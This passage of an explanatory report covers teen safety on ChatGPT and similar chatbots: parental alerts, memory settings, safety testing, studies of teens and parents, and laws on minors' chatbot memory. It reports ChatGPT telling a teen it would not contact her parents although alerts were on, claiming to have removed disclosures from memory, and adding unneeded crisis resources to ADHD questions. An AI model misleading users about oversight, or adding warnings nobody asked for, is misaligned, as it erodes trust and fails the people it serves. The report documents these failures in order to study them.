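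The three-hour wait matters to families regardless of who is right about the test. A mother who links the accounts at nine in the evening because her son seems desperate may get no alert about anything he writes before midnight. OpenAI doesn't say whether it checks those earlier messages once the alerts are working.

Common Sense Media draws the bolder conclusion that alerts depend on how much sensitive history an account has built up, not on how serious a message is. Only accounts that testers had used for weeks produced alerts. If this is right, a teenager who deletes chats or opens a new linked account also makes an alert less likely, and one who has used ChatGPT only for homework may get little protection in a first crisis.

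The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Unlike the new accounts, the ones that produced alerts were also paid, had been linked for longer, and received hundreds of prompts from the testers, which gave the system many more chances to react. One of the alerts before the launch also came three hours after the first crisis-level message, which doesn't fit a system that needs weeks of history. The waiting period and random misses could each explain part of the pattern.

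### What ChatGPT did with what it remembered

Researchers at Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They did not evaluate parental alerts. They found that the chatbots could recall what a user had said earlier in a conversation but couldn't tell which details mattered, a problem they called "memory without judgment." In one long conversation about an imagined relationship with a celebrity, ChatGPT treated clear signs of psychosis as relationship trouble.

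Claude was better at connecting scattered signs, although Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18. ChatGPT was the only one of the four that took the teenager's age into account, for example by suggesting a trusted adult. The medical experts found its tailored advice quite helpful, but worried that a teenager who felt so well understood would be less likely to turn to people. If a parent switches memory off, the advice will be less tailored and the teenager will feel less well understood. ChatGPT can probably still suit its advice to the teenager's age, since it can get that from the account.

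Later tests found similar gaps. In *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried*, New York Times columnist Chen reported that the teen version missed some warnings of suicide before it reacted properly.

In the 2026 assessment, a tester using a 13-year-old's linked account described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all and tell nobody. ChatGPT answered, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory", but also recommended talking to an adult.

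It is unclear how much ChatGPT removed, since deleting a memory doesn't delete the chat it came from. Some teenagers who say they were joking are telling the truth, but a sudden request to forget symptoms of psychosis is itself a warning sign. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat such requests as relevant to safety. OpenAI could do that without refusing the request, by deleting the personal notes and keeping a short safety summary.

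In another test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old with a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though alerts were on. This was narrowly true, because OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert. But a girl who believed ChatGPT and then learned that her parents had received an alert would reasonably feel that it had lied to her.

When no alert arrives, the teenager has only the chatbot's reply, and those replies got better in one way and worse in others after the launch. Among the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share naming a helpline fell from 33% to 23%. Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to these prompts had contained at least one question before the launch, and only 13% did afterward. That is a loss for a teenager like Sam, because asking a question is the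 quickest way to find out whether he is actually in danger. The teen version may not be the cause of these changes, since the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing.

Break reminders, which suggest that a teenager stop for a while, rarely appeared. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT seems to track the length of each chat rather than the total time spent, so starting a new chat resets the count.

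### Leaving the linked account

A Washington Post columnist got around OpenAI's parental controls in five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. The new account was not linked to a parent, so OpenAI had no parent to alert.

OpenAI's age prediction is supposed to move a teenager who poses as an adult into the teen version. Common Sense Media tested this with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats about middle-school classes, locker combinations, puberty and needing their parents' permission. Some said outright that they were 13. None of the accounts changed to the teen version.

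According to Engadget, ChatGPT acknowledged in some replies that the user was 13 and saved the age to memory. The age was therefore available to personalise replies, but it did not trigger the protections that depend on it. Age prediction might have worked with more time, since OpenAI also considers how long an account has existed, but a teenager in trouble can write a lot to the chatbot in a week.

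The Family Online Safety Institute found related problems a year earlier using a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* identified weak age checks, delays before restrictions took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases inside the chat. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) dates the test to November 2025 and cautions that it can't show how the current teen version performs. OpenAI has since joined the institute, which creates a possible conflict of interest in the group's future publications about ChatGPT.

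### False alarms and the people who check them

These tests are much better evidence about missed alerts than about unnecessary ones. Common Sense Media's testers wrote messages describing crises and waited for alerts, so a system that alerted parents to every message would have done very well. The group did find that ChatGPT's replies offered crisis resources unnecessarily. ChatGPT included one in its replies to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the group's experts thought none of the prompts needed it. If parents received unnecessary alerts that often, they would soon learn to ignore them.

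As with safety summaries, false alarms are hard to avoid when few users are in danger. OpenAI hasn't published its rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000,000 linked teenagers and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in danger. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,200 teenagers (1,500 × 0.80) and wrongly flags about 4,990 (998,500 × 0.005). About 19% of its flags are correct, and it misses 300 teenagers who are in danger.

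If OpenAI sent every flag straight to a parent, four out of five alerts would be mistakes. Human reviewers can reduce that share. Suppose they pass on 90% of real cases and reject 90% of false ones.

| In one week | Detector alone | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about teenagers in danger | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Alerts about teenagers not in danger | About 4,990 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 19% | 68% |
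| Teenagers in danger whose parents hear nothing | 300 | 420 |

Human review keeps about 4,500 families from getting a frightening message, but 120 more families miss one they needed. Reviewers would get a new case about every 98 seconds, around the clock. At ten minutes a case, that is about 1,030 hours of work a week, or 26 people working full time. OpenAI would need more people to review each case within an hour at three in the morning.

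Privacy would suffer too, because each week strangers would read the chats of nearly 5,000 teenagers who were in no danger. Many parents would accept that, but I suspect fewer teenagers would.

Making the detector more sensitive doesn't remove the problem. If it caught 95% of teenagers in danger but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would find 225 more who were in danger and send reviewers almost 15,000 more false cases. Better information about each case would help most, and earlier chats could sometimes supply it. For example, a reviewer who can see that a boy has written horror stories all term will read a violent paragraph differently.

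### The comparison nobody has made

None of these tests measured whether switching memory off changes the chance of an alert. Common Sense Media kept memory on for its standard tests, and Ersoz and colleagues did not compare the two settings. OpenAI's help page mentions no effect of the switch on alerts, which only suggests that there is none.

A proper test would use pairs of linked accounts that are identical except for memory. Testers would have to wait well over three hours after linking them, then enter the same conversations on the same days for several weeks. The conversations should become worrying only gradually, since software can flag explicit messages one at a time. Testers should also run harmless versions of the conversations to catch false alarms. In another set of accounts, they could keep memory on but delete the early chats, which would show whether the stored record matters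 more than the memory built from it.

A test of whether memory affects alerts would also need far more accounts than anyone has used so far. If half the accounts with memory on produced an alert and 30% of those with memory off did, testers would need about 90 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. OpenAI could run such a test on its own systems much more easily than outsiders can, and without waiting for emails.

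## Studies of teenagers and parents: attachment, privacy and use of controls

Researchers have to study real families, not invented teenagers, to learn whether teenagers grow attached to chatbots or stop confiding in them after a parent gets an alert. So far, they have mostly studied small or self-selected groups.

### Attachment in 318 Reddit posts

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) studied what teenagers wrote about depending on Character.AI. The researchers searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "obsess", "attach" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be written by 13- to 17-year-olds, then checked its selections by hand and kept 318 posts from 291 accounts.

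The team drew its labels for why teenagers started and stopped from the posts. For heavy use, it applied an existing six-part model of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, is painful to give up, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws them back after they quit. One researcher coded the posts and discussed the decisions with the others, so a second reader might have labelled some posts differently.

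| What the teenager described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with their own use | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to the characters | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI ahead of everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Using it to cope with stress or distress | 39 | 12.3% |
| Wanting advice on how to quit | 36 | 11% |
| Anger or sadness about changes to the site | 22 | 6.9% |
| Using it less after making friends or starting a relationship | 18 | 5.7% |
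| Going back after quitting | 15 | 4.7% |

These figures don't show how common attachment is among teenagers who use Character.AI, because the search terms selected people who were worried about it. Teenagers who tried the app briefly and lost interest had no reason to post. The figures could also be too low for the teenagers who did post, since some who had quit and gone back might not have mentioned it.

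Several teenagers described deleting the app when they were thinking clearly and reinstalling it when they felt low. Others stopped using it almost without noticing once they had a boyfriend or friends to see. In seventeen posts, users said they left because stricter filters had made the conversations too dull.

None of the study's labels concerns memory, but in the discussion Namvarpour and colleagues write that personalisation, memory and the use of several media make overreliance "harder to disentangle from authentic-feeling relationships". This is only a hypothesis, though a sensible one, about the difficulty of telling dependence apart from a relationship. People sometimes stretch it into a claim that memory makes a chatbot harder to quit, which the study can't support because it didn't compare chatbots with and without memory.

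Namvarpour and colleagues also see some benefit in chatbot memory. They cite earlier research in which people felt valued when a chatbot remembered a health complaint and asked about it later. The researchers prefer this kind of consistency to flowery sympathy.

### Fairplay's case for switching memory off

Josh Golin of Fairplay argues that a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Engadget treats the Drexel study as apparent support for this argument, but the support is weak, for the reasons above.

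In September 2025, Fairplay (2025) also criticised OpenAI for relying on parents to manage teenagers' use instead of making the product safe to begin with. When the teen version launched a year later, the group's lawyer Brendan Bouffard pointed out that long-term memory was still not restricted by default. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, he called the lack of automatic protections "a major gap in safety".

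The argument about defaults is the better of the two. Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* explains that a parent who wants memory off needs their own ChatGPT account. The parent must then get the teenager to link to it, and must find the right switch. If memory is harmful, teenagers whose parents never do this remain exposed. If memory is harmless but off by default, a girl with dyslexia would only have to turn it on, or explain each time how she likes her reading broken up.

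It is unclear whether turning memory off would reduce teenagers' attachment to chatbots by much. In experiments, memory made some chatbots more agreeable, which may well encourage attachment. But teenagers who wrote about Character.AI on Reddit also valued that it didn't judge them and that they could tell it things they couldn't tell anyone they knew. A chatbot without memory can offer both at any hour. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend when a teenager treats it like a person. Turning memory off does not directly change this.

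Surveys of dependence on AI don't isolate the effect of memory either. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI. In *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, Gallagher (2026) reports that 20% of the young users, and 42% of the daily ones, would find it hard to go without it. Some may rely on it because they are lonely, and others because they use it for schoolwork.

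OpenAI's own figures seem more reassuring. In its first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, the company said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours straight, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. But an average is a poor guide to the heaviest users, the group Fairplay worries about. OpenAI added that over 80% of the teenagers with three-hour sessions had made at least one request related to learning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports. A teenager who spent the evening talking about a breakup would be included in that 80% after asking a single question about schoolwork.

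OpenAI could test Golin's argument by turning memory off by default for a random half of new teen accounts, then comparing the two groups' late-night use and emotional reliance after three months. Its existing data might also help, because the memory default varies by region. But teenagers in different regions differ in many other ways, so the random test would be much more convincing.

### Losing a companion that remembers

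Some teenagers grieve when they lose a chatbot character. On Reddit, one was upset that several favourite characters had been deleted, but admitted that the dependence had been unhealthy. Another had built a life story with a character that stopped working and wondered whether it was normal to cry about it. A third couldn't sleep before an expected update because they feared that a chatbot "lover" would be gone by morning.

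Namvarpour and colleagues report similar distress after Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. They conclude that forced endings can cause shock rather than relief. They recommend natural stopping points and a way to save a conversation before leaving it. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* quotes one of the researchers, Afsaneh Razi, asking for "off-ramps" that let users leave on their own terms.

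This evidence only partly applies to a parent who turns off ChatGPT's memory. The Reddit teenagers lost a character altogether, whereas these teenagers would still have ChatGPT and their old chats. The loss would probably be milder for most of them. For a few it might be stranger, because the chatbot they still talk to would suddenly stop using what they had told it in earlier chats. Nobody seems to have studied how teenagers react to that change.

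A parent who plans to turn off a chatbot's memory can easily tell the teenager beforehand. A teenager who knows when it will happen, and that old conversations will stay, is less likely to feel that someone has taken away a friend behind their back.

### What parents want to see

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. Half of the parents had a child aged 13 or older.

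The researchers worried that many parents don't know what children ask chatbots, so they prepared examples. They had a language model invent children of various ages and write a question from each, with a chatbot's reply. After the researchers removed duplicates, four other parents rated the remaining 66 exchanges for realism and for how much they would worry if their own child had that conversation. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that parents disagreed about. The children's messages in these included "I love you" and questions about how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught, get only perfect marks, and open a door without a key.

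In 45-minute interviews, the 24 parents looked at as many of these as they could. They said whether each one concerned them, how they would change the reply, and whether they would want to know about it.

Parents often cared more about why the child was asking than about the answer. Twenty saw possible harmful intent in at least one question, and 14 wanted the chatbot to find out what the child meant before it answered or refused. One parent thought the refusal to help with the locked door made the chatbot look broken, because the question could be read in more than one way. In the exchange about perfect marks, another wanted the chatbot to ask what the child was struggling with. Ten parents wanted it to send the child to a parent or family member for some questions.

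Twenty parents wanted to receive alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries, with many wanting more than one of these. Neither OpenAI nor Meta offers parents full transcripts. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. What parents wanted to see depended more on the child's age and personality than on the subject of the conversation, which is a reason not to use a single fixed setting for everyone from 13 to 17.

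A few parents raised their children's privacy as a concern. Some expected to monitor less as a child got older, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without fearing that a parent would review it. Others thought that constant access might feel intrusive but that safety came first.

A sample of 24 can show what kinds of things parents want, but not how many parents in the country want each. Watching a series of alarming examples may also have made these parents want alerts more than they usually would. Driscoll and colleagues didn't interview any children.

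The study's main limitation for longitudinal risk is that every example was a single question and answer. The researchers had tried longer conversations, but these took parents three to five times as long to check and raised much the same concerns. Using single exchanges was reasonable for a 45-minute interview, but it meant that no parent saw a pattern like Sam's three requests and had to decide whether they would want an alert about it. The researchers also didn't ask about memory, so we don't know whether these parents would have switched it off.

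### How many families use the controls

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Torney and Radesky's question about how many families have linked accounts. Neither The Indian Express nor InfoCom mentions such a figure in its coverage of the October report. OpenAI counted the teenagers who used its learning visualisations in one week (nearly 1.2 million) and its Study Mode (more than 180,000), so it must also know how many have a linked parent. There is no comparable public figure for supervised teenagers who use Meta AI.

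The share of teenagers who link their ChatGPT accounts to a parent's could be small, judging by an older figure from Snapchat. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's, which is 2% of the app's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States. ChatGPT's rate may be higher, because its controls have had far more publicity and parents may worry more about chatbots than they did about Snapchat. But at Snapchat's rate, even an alert system that worked perfectly would not help 98% of teenagers.

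Many parents haven't yet considered linking their account to their teenager's. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their own teenager did, and about three in ten weren't sure. Roughly four in ten of the 1,458 parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. Only 18% were comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support or advice from one.

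In households earning less than $30,000 a year, 43% of parents had discussed chatbots with their teenager, compared with 56% in higher-income households. Three in ten lower-income parents accepted the use of chatbots for emotional support, a larger share than among higher-income parents. If lower-income parents are also less likely to link their accounts to their teenager's, alerts will be least common in families where teenagers may have the fewest alternatives to a chatbot for support.

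In Driscoll and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot said they monitored it or had adjusted its settings. Parents who volunteer for a study of parental controls are probably more attentive than most, so the true rate is likely lower.

### What teenagers tell their parents

Teenagers have said very little to researchers about chatbot alerts in particular. The Reddit posts offer some indirect evidence. In 18 of them, teenagers were ashamed of how much they used Character.AI, and often hid it. Only ten mentioned concern from family or friends. Namvarpour and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that teenagers rarely told their families about chatbot use and that strict surveillance damaged trust.

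*Who is Responsible for Teens' AI Companion Overreliance?* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) examines the replies to such posts. Commenters who discussed responsibility often assigned it to parents and companies rather than teenagers, but they disagreed about whether restrictions would undermine teenagers' autonomy. Commenters can be any age, so this isn't a survey of teenage opinion.

For *Parental Monitoring* (2000), Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. They measured how much the parents knew about their children's lives and compared three ways they could learn it: the teenager volunteers it, the parent asks, or the parent sets rules that require the teenager to report. Most of the parents' knowledge came from what teenagers chose to tell them, although researchers had long treated such knowledge as a sign of good monitoring. This disclosure also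 explained more of the link between parents' knowledge and good behaviour than parents' questions or rules did. Teenagers who felt controlled tended to be doing worse.

A survey at one point in time can't show whether telling parents more keeps teenagers out of trouble, or whether teenagers who stay out of trouble tell their parents more simply because they have less to hide. Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler replied in 2004 with American data in which parents' control seemed to matter. Kerr, Stattin and Burk followed Swedish families for two years and reported in 2010 that teenagers' disclosure predicted what parents later knew, while parents' questions and rules did not.

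The research most relevant to the worry about alerts is by Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013), and it suggests that snooping may leave parents less informed than before. They followed 497 Dutch adolescents and found that when teenagers felt their parents had invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, this was partly because the teenagers had become more secretive.

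None of these studies involved a chatbot, and sending a brief alert without a transcript differs from reading someone's diary. A teenager who knew about the alerts when she linked her account may not see an alert as an invasion of privacy.

The disclosure research is also about ordinary life, such as where a teenager goes after school. It gives parents a good reason not to demand transcripts of homework chats, but it is a much weaker argument against alerts about suicide. A teenager in that much danger may volunteer the least, and Adam Raine's parents could not rely on what he chose to tell them.

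### Whether alerts drive teenagers elsewhere

One parent in Driscoll and colleagues' study suspected that a child would ask a chatbot about starting a fire because the child expected the chatbot not to tell anyone. If teenagers confide in chatbots because they expect secrecy, alerts to parents could stop them from confiding. A teenager whose parent has received an alert may move to temporary chats, delete conversations as they go, unlink their account, open another or switch to a different company's chatbot.

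No company or research group appears to have published data on whether alerts to parents lead teenagers to switch to other chatbots. Six of the 318 Reddit posts described trying similar sites, but those teenagers were unhappy with Character.AI's changes, and nobody had alerted their parents. The columnist who got around the controls in five minutes showed that leaving is easy, but not that teenagers do it. Driscoll and colleagues list evasion among the limitations of their proposals and leave to future research how alerts affect children's willingness to disclose concerns.

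Alerts could still help even if they led some teenagers to move to unlinked accounts. Suppose 100 teenagers with linked accounts are in danger and alerts would catch 80 of them. If 30 of the 100 moved because of the alerts, the system would catch 56 of the remaining 70, at the same 80% rate. But the 30 who moved may be worse off than if alerts had never existed, because a new account registered to an adult has weaker content rules and none of the earlier chats that might have led ChatGPT to treat a request with caution.

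OpenAI could measure much of this without reading any more conversations. When its software flags a linked teenager's messages, reviewers send an alert in some cases and narrowly decide against it in others. The company could compare how many teenagers in each group unlink, delete chats or start using temporary ones over the following 30 days. Both groups would have been going through a difficult time, so a large difference would probably come from the alert. OpenAI's data wouldn't show moves to another company's chatbot, so somebody would have to ask the teenagers about those.

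## Law: who may erase or switch off a minor's record

So far, companies such as OpenAI and Meta have mostly decided for themselves what a parent can switch off and what a teenager can delete. New York and California will start making some of those decisions in 2027. Older privacy laws already give either the parent or the child a right to delete the minor's data, depending on the country and, in the United States, on the child's age.

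### The break at age 13

The main US law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), stops applying when a child turns 13. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), which implements the act, defines a child as someone under 13.

Parents have strong rights over a younger child's information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) already let them find out what a company had collected from their child, refuse further use of it and order its deletion. The current section is still titled *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child* (eCFR, 2026). The child has no matching right, so a parent can have a 10-year-old's chats erased whether or not the child agrees. Under the Federal Trade Commission's April 2025 amendments, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), companies may no longer keep a child's information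 indefinitely.

A parent's rights under COPPA end when the child turns 13, and they don't pass to the child. Teenagers with linked accounts are all too old for COPPA, so their families depend on state law and on whatever each company chooses to offer.

### Erasure in the EU and the UK

In the European Union, the right to erasure belongs to the person the data describes, at any age. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists the grounds for erasure, such as when the company no longer needs the data, or when the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. Another ground covers data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent. The regulation's preamble explains that a child may consent without fully understanding the risks and later want the data erased, even as an adult. For example, a 25-year-old could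 ask a chatbot company to erase what she told its chatbot at 14.

Parents have a smaller role. If a company relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though each country can set a lower age, down to 13. Giving consent doesn't transfer the right to erasure to the parent.

The UK kept these rules after it left the EU and lets children consent to data processing from age 13. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, a child who understands the right can use it without a parent. Scottish law presumes that children can do so from age 12. A parent can act for a child who is too young to understand the right or who has authorised the parent to act, but a 15-year-old would normally make the request herself.

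The regulator's children's code also requires a company that offers parental controls to explain them to the child in suitable language. If a parent can monitor the child's activity, the child must see an obvious sign of it. The code doesn't let the child refuse monitoring. Meta's topic list probably counts as monitoring, and teenagers can already see it. It is less clear whether safety alerts count, because the parent sees nothing until the company sends one. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account.

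### California's two older rights

Since 2015, California law has let registered users under 18 remove what they have posted on a website or app, and it gives parents no role in the process. The law defines posted material as something that another user can access, so an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT doesn't qualify, though one that a teenager has shared through a public link might. A company can comply by hiding a post while keeping a copy on its servers.

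The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a company to delete personal information it collected from them, and a parent can make the request for a minor child. A teenager and a parent can therefore each ask for the record to be erased, but the act doesn't make clear who prevails if they disagree.

The same act gives a right of access, and California's newest chatbot law specifically preserves a parent's ability to use that right for a child's data. A parent in California might therefore have a legal way to get transcripts that OpenAI's support staff say they can't provide. It is unclear whether a company would have to hand over a 17-year-old's chats if the teenager objected.

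### When memory is part of the definition

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on minors and companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* defines these as systems that can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For known minors, they must also limit sexual content and remind them at least every three hours to take a break, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 243 has no rule on memory, deletion, parental settings or notice to parents.

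New York's first companion law, Article 47, covers systems that simulate a relationship by doing three things: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters, according to the text on the New York State Senate website. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 doesn't mention retaining information.

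The difference could matter for safety because Article 47 requires companies to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm only in systems that meet its definition. The definition joins its three parts with "and", so a company that turned memory off for all users could argue that its chatbot was no longer an AI companion and that the duty no longer applied. A court might well reject that argument. California's definition is safer in this respect because a chatbot without memory could still meet it by sustaining a relationship in one long thread.

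### New limits on memory

Two state laws signed in autumn 2026, and two bills in the US Senate, limit directly what a chatbot may remember about a minor.

| Measure | Earlier information the chatbot may use | Who can change the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Adam's Law | None by default under 16; at 16 and 17, memory may be on if the company has guardrails | A parent with a linked account | Signed; memory rules start 1 July 2027 |
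| New York, Article 48 | Nothing on health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or over 12 hours old | Nobody | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Only what the minor entered in the current session, which lasts three days at most | A parent, up to 30 days | Passed Senate committee |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | The least the settings allow, unless a parent chooses more | A parent with a family account | Passed Senate committee |

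### Adam's Law in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines "persistent conversational memory" as using earlier conversations in future ones. Companies must turn this off by default for minors, and only a parent with a linked account can turn it on. ChatGPT's memory is currently on by default in most places, so OpenAI would have to change that for younger Californian teenagers.

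The definition excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences, so OpenAI's safety summaries would still be legal. The exception for preferences could be a fairly large loophole, since a company could describe many saved memories as preferences.

The rules are looser at 16 and 17. A company may provide memory by default if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop memory from reinforcing or extending earlier conversations on risky topics. This condition is consistent with the experiments in which ordinary memories made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. At these ages, stored chats that the teenager can choose to continue don't count as memory unless the company uses them to build a lasting profile. The law makes this exception only for older teenagers, which suggests that a 14-year-old may need a parent's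 permission to continue an earlier chat.

The law lets a company respond to a threat of suicide or self-harm without alerting a parent. If the company determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis helpline, notify a linked parent as soon as practicable (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), or do both. An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm.

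These rules also benefit teenagers. Companies must tell those with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified, and again when the parent is notified, so teenagers in California should no longer first learn about an alert from a parent.

There may be a gap between California's current special rules for known minors and their replacements. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1119 deletes the current rules, which are in SB 243. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacements. The crisis protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

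### New York's 12-hour limit

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. Unlike Article 47, it applies whether or not a chatbot has memory. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for limited tools such as customer service bots. It applies to anyone the company hasn't determined to be an adult. At the end of November, El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

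The 12-hour limit applies within a single thread as well as between chats, so it covers a teenager who confides in the same conversation every night. ChatGPT's memory switch doesn't affect that case. But the limit is also very broad. If a boy mentions his peanut allergy on Monday, the chatbot can't use that fact when he asks for a recipe on Thursday, even if he and his parents want it to.

At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). The law bans using the information but doesn't require anyone to delete it, so the old chats can remain in the account, where a teenager can still read them.

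Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). "Matters personal to the user" is surely one of them, because it could mean a breakup or a favourite band. The state's attorney general can issue rules to clarify the phrase and can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

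### Other states and Congress

By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, which Eichen and Leong (2026) found more alike than different in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. Most require disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a response to expressions of self-harm, and extra protections for minors. Colorado's governor signed that state's law in May. Its sponsors told Colorado Politics that it requires companies to offer mental health resources when users show signs of distress (*Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors*, 2026).

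Some of these laws also treat children under 13 differently from older teenagers. According to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026), Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa require tools that let parents manage the privacy and account settings of children under 13. For older teenagers, these states require related tools only as appropriate to the risk. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado require the tools for parents of all minors.

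An August draft of the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would let a chatbot base its replies only on what the minor had entered in the current session. A session would end after 12 hours without a message, or three days after it began. A parent could lengthen both periods, but no session could last more than 30 days. Sam sent his three requests over a little more than two weeks, so by default each would fall in a separate session. If his mother had set the session length to 30 days and the allowed gap between messages to at least ten days, the chatbot could have used all three.

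Supporters of the bill want to prevent manipulation. In EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), advocates argue that companies shouldn't build an open-ended memory of a child's conversations or repeatedly draw on the child's fears. This is a good argument against personalisation but not against safety summaries.

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would give parents much more power. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account. The parent could then choose to set up a family account, which would let them decide how long the teenager's messages stay in the memory the chatbot uses to reply before being deleted. The parent could also read a full record of the conversations, which neither OpenAI nor Meta allows. The bill as introduced would alert parents to attempts to get around the controls, but its alert provisions do not mention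 self-harm.

A third bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026).

None of these bills seems close to becoming law. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the first two as having passed committee by late August. In June, the House passed its own child-safety package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

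### A duty to delete and a duty to notice

Suppose a girl in New York tells ChatGPT on Friday that she wants to die, and on Sunday asks how many of her grandmother's tablets are safe to take. With a safety summary of Friday's conversation, ChatGPT could treat Sunday's question with more care. From January, using that summary may be illegal in New York, because Article 48 restricts the use of information about a minor's mental health from earlier sessions and has no exception for safety. Another clause bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, so even asking a teenager how he is before helping him with a letter could be a violation.

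OpenAI could argue that Article 47 still requires it to detect signs of suicide, but it can do that within a single chat, so the two laws don't strictly contradict each other. The attorney general could resolve the tension between them with a rule that explicitly permits safety summaries. Article 48 probably doesn't stop human reviewers from reading old chats before they alert a parent, since its bans concern what happens during the chatbot's conversation with the user.

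The Youth AI Privacy Act has a similar flaw. It would let companies process minors' messages to identify and address risks of harm, but its section on chatbot replies doesn't include that exception. Read literally, the Act would let a company use last week's chats to decide to alert a parent, but not to make the chatbot's next answer safer.

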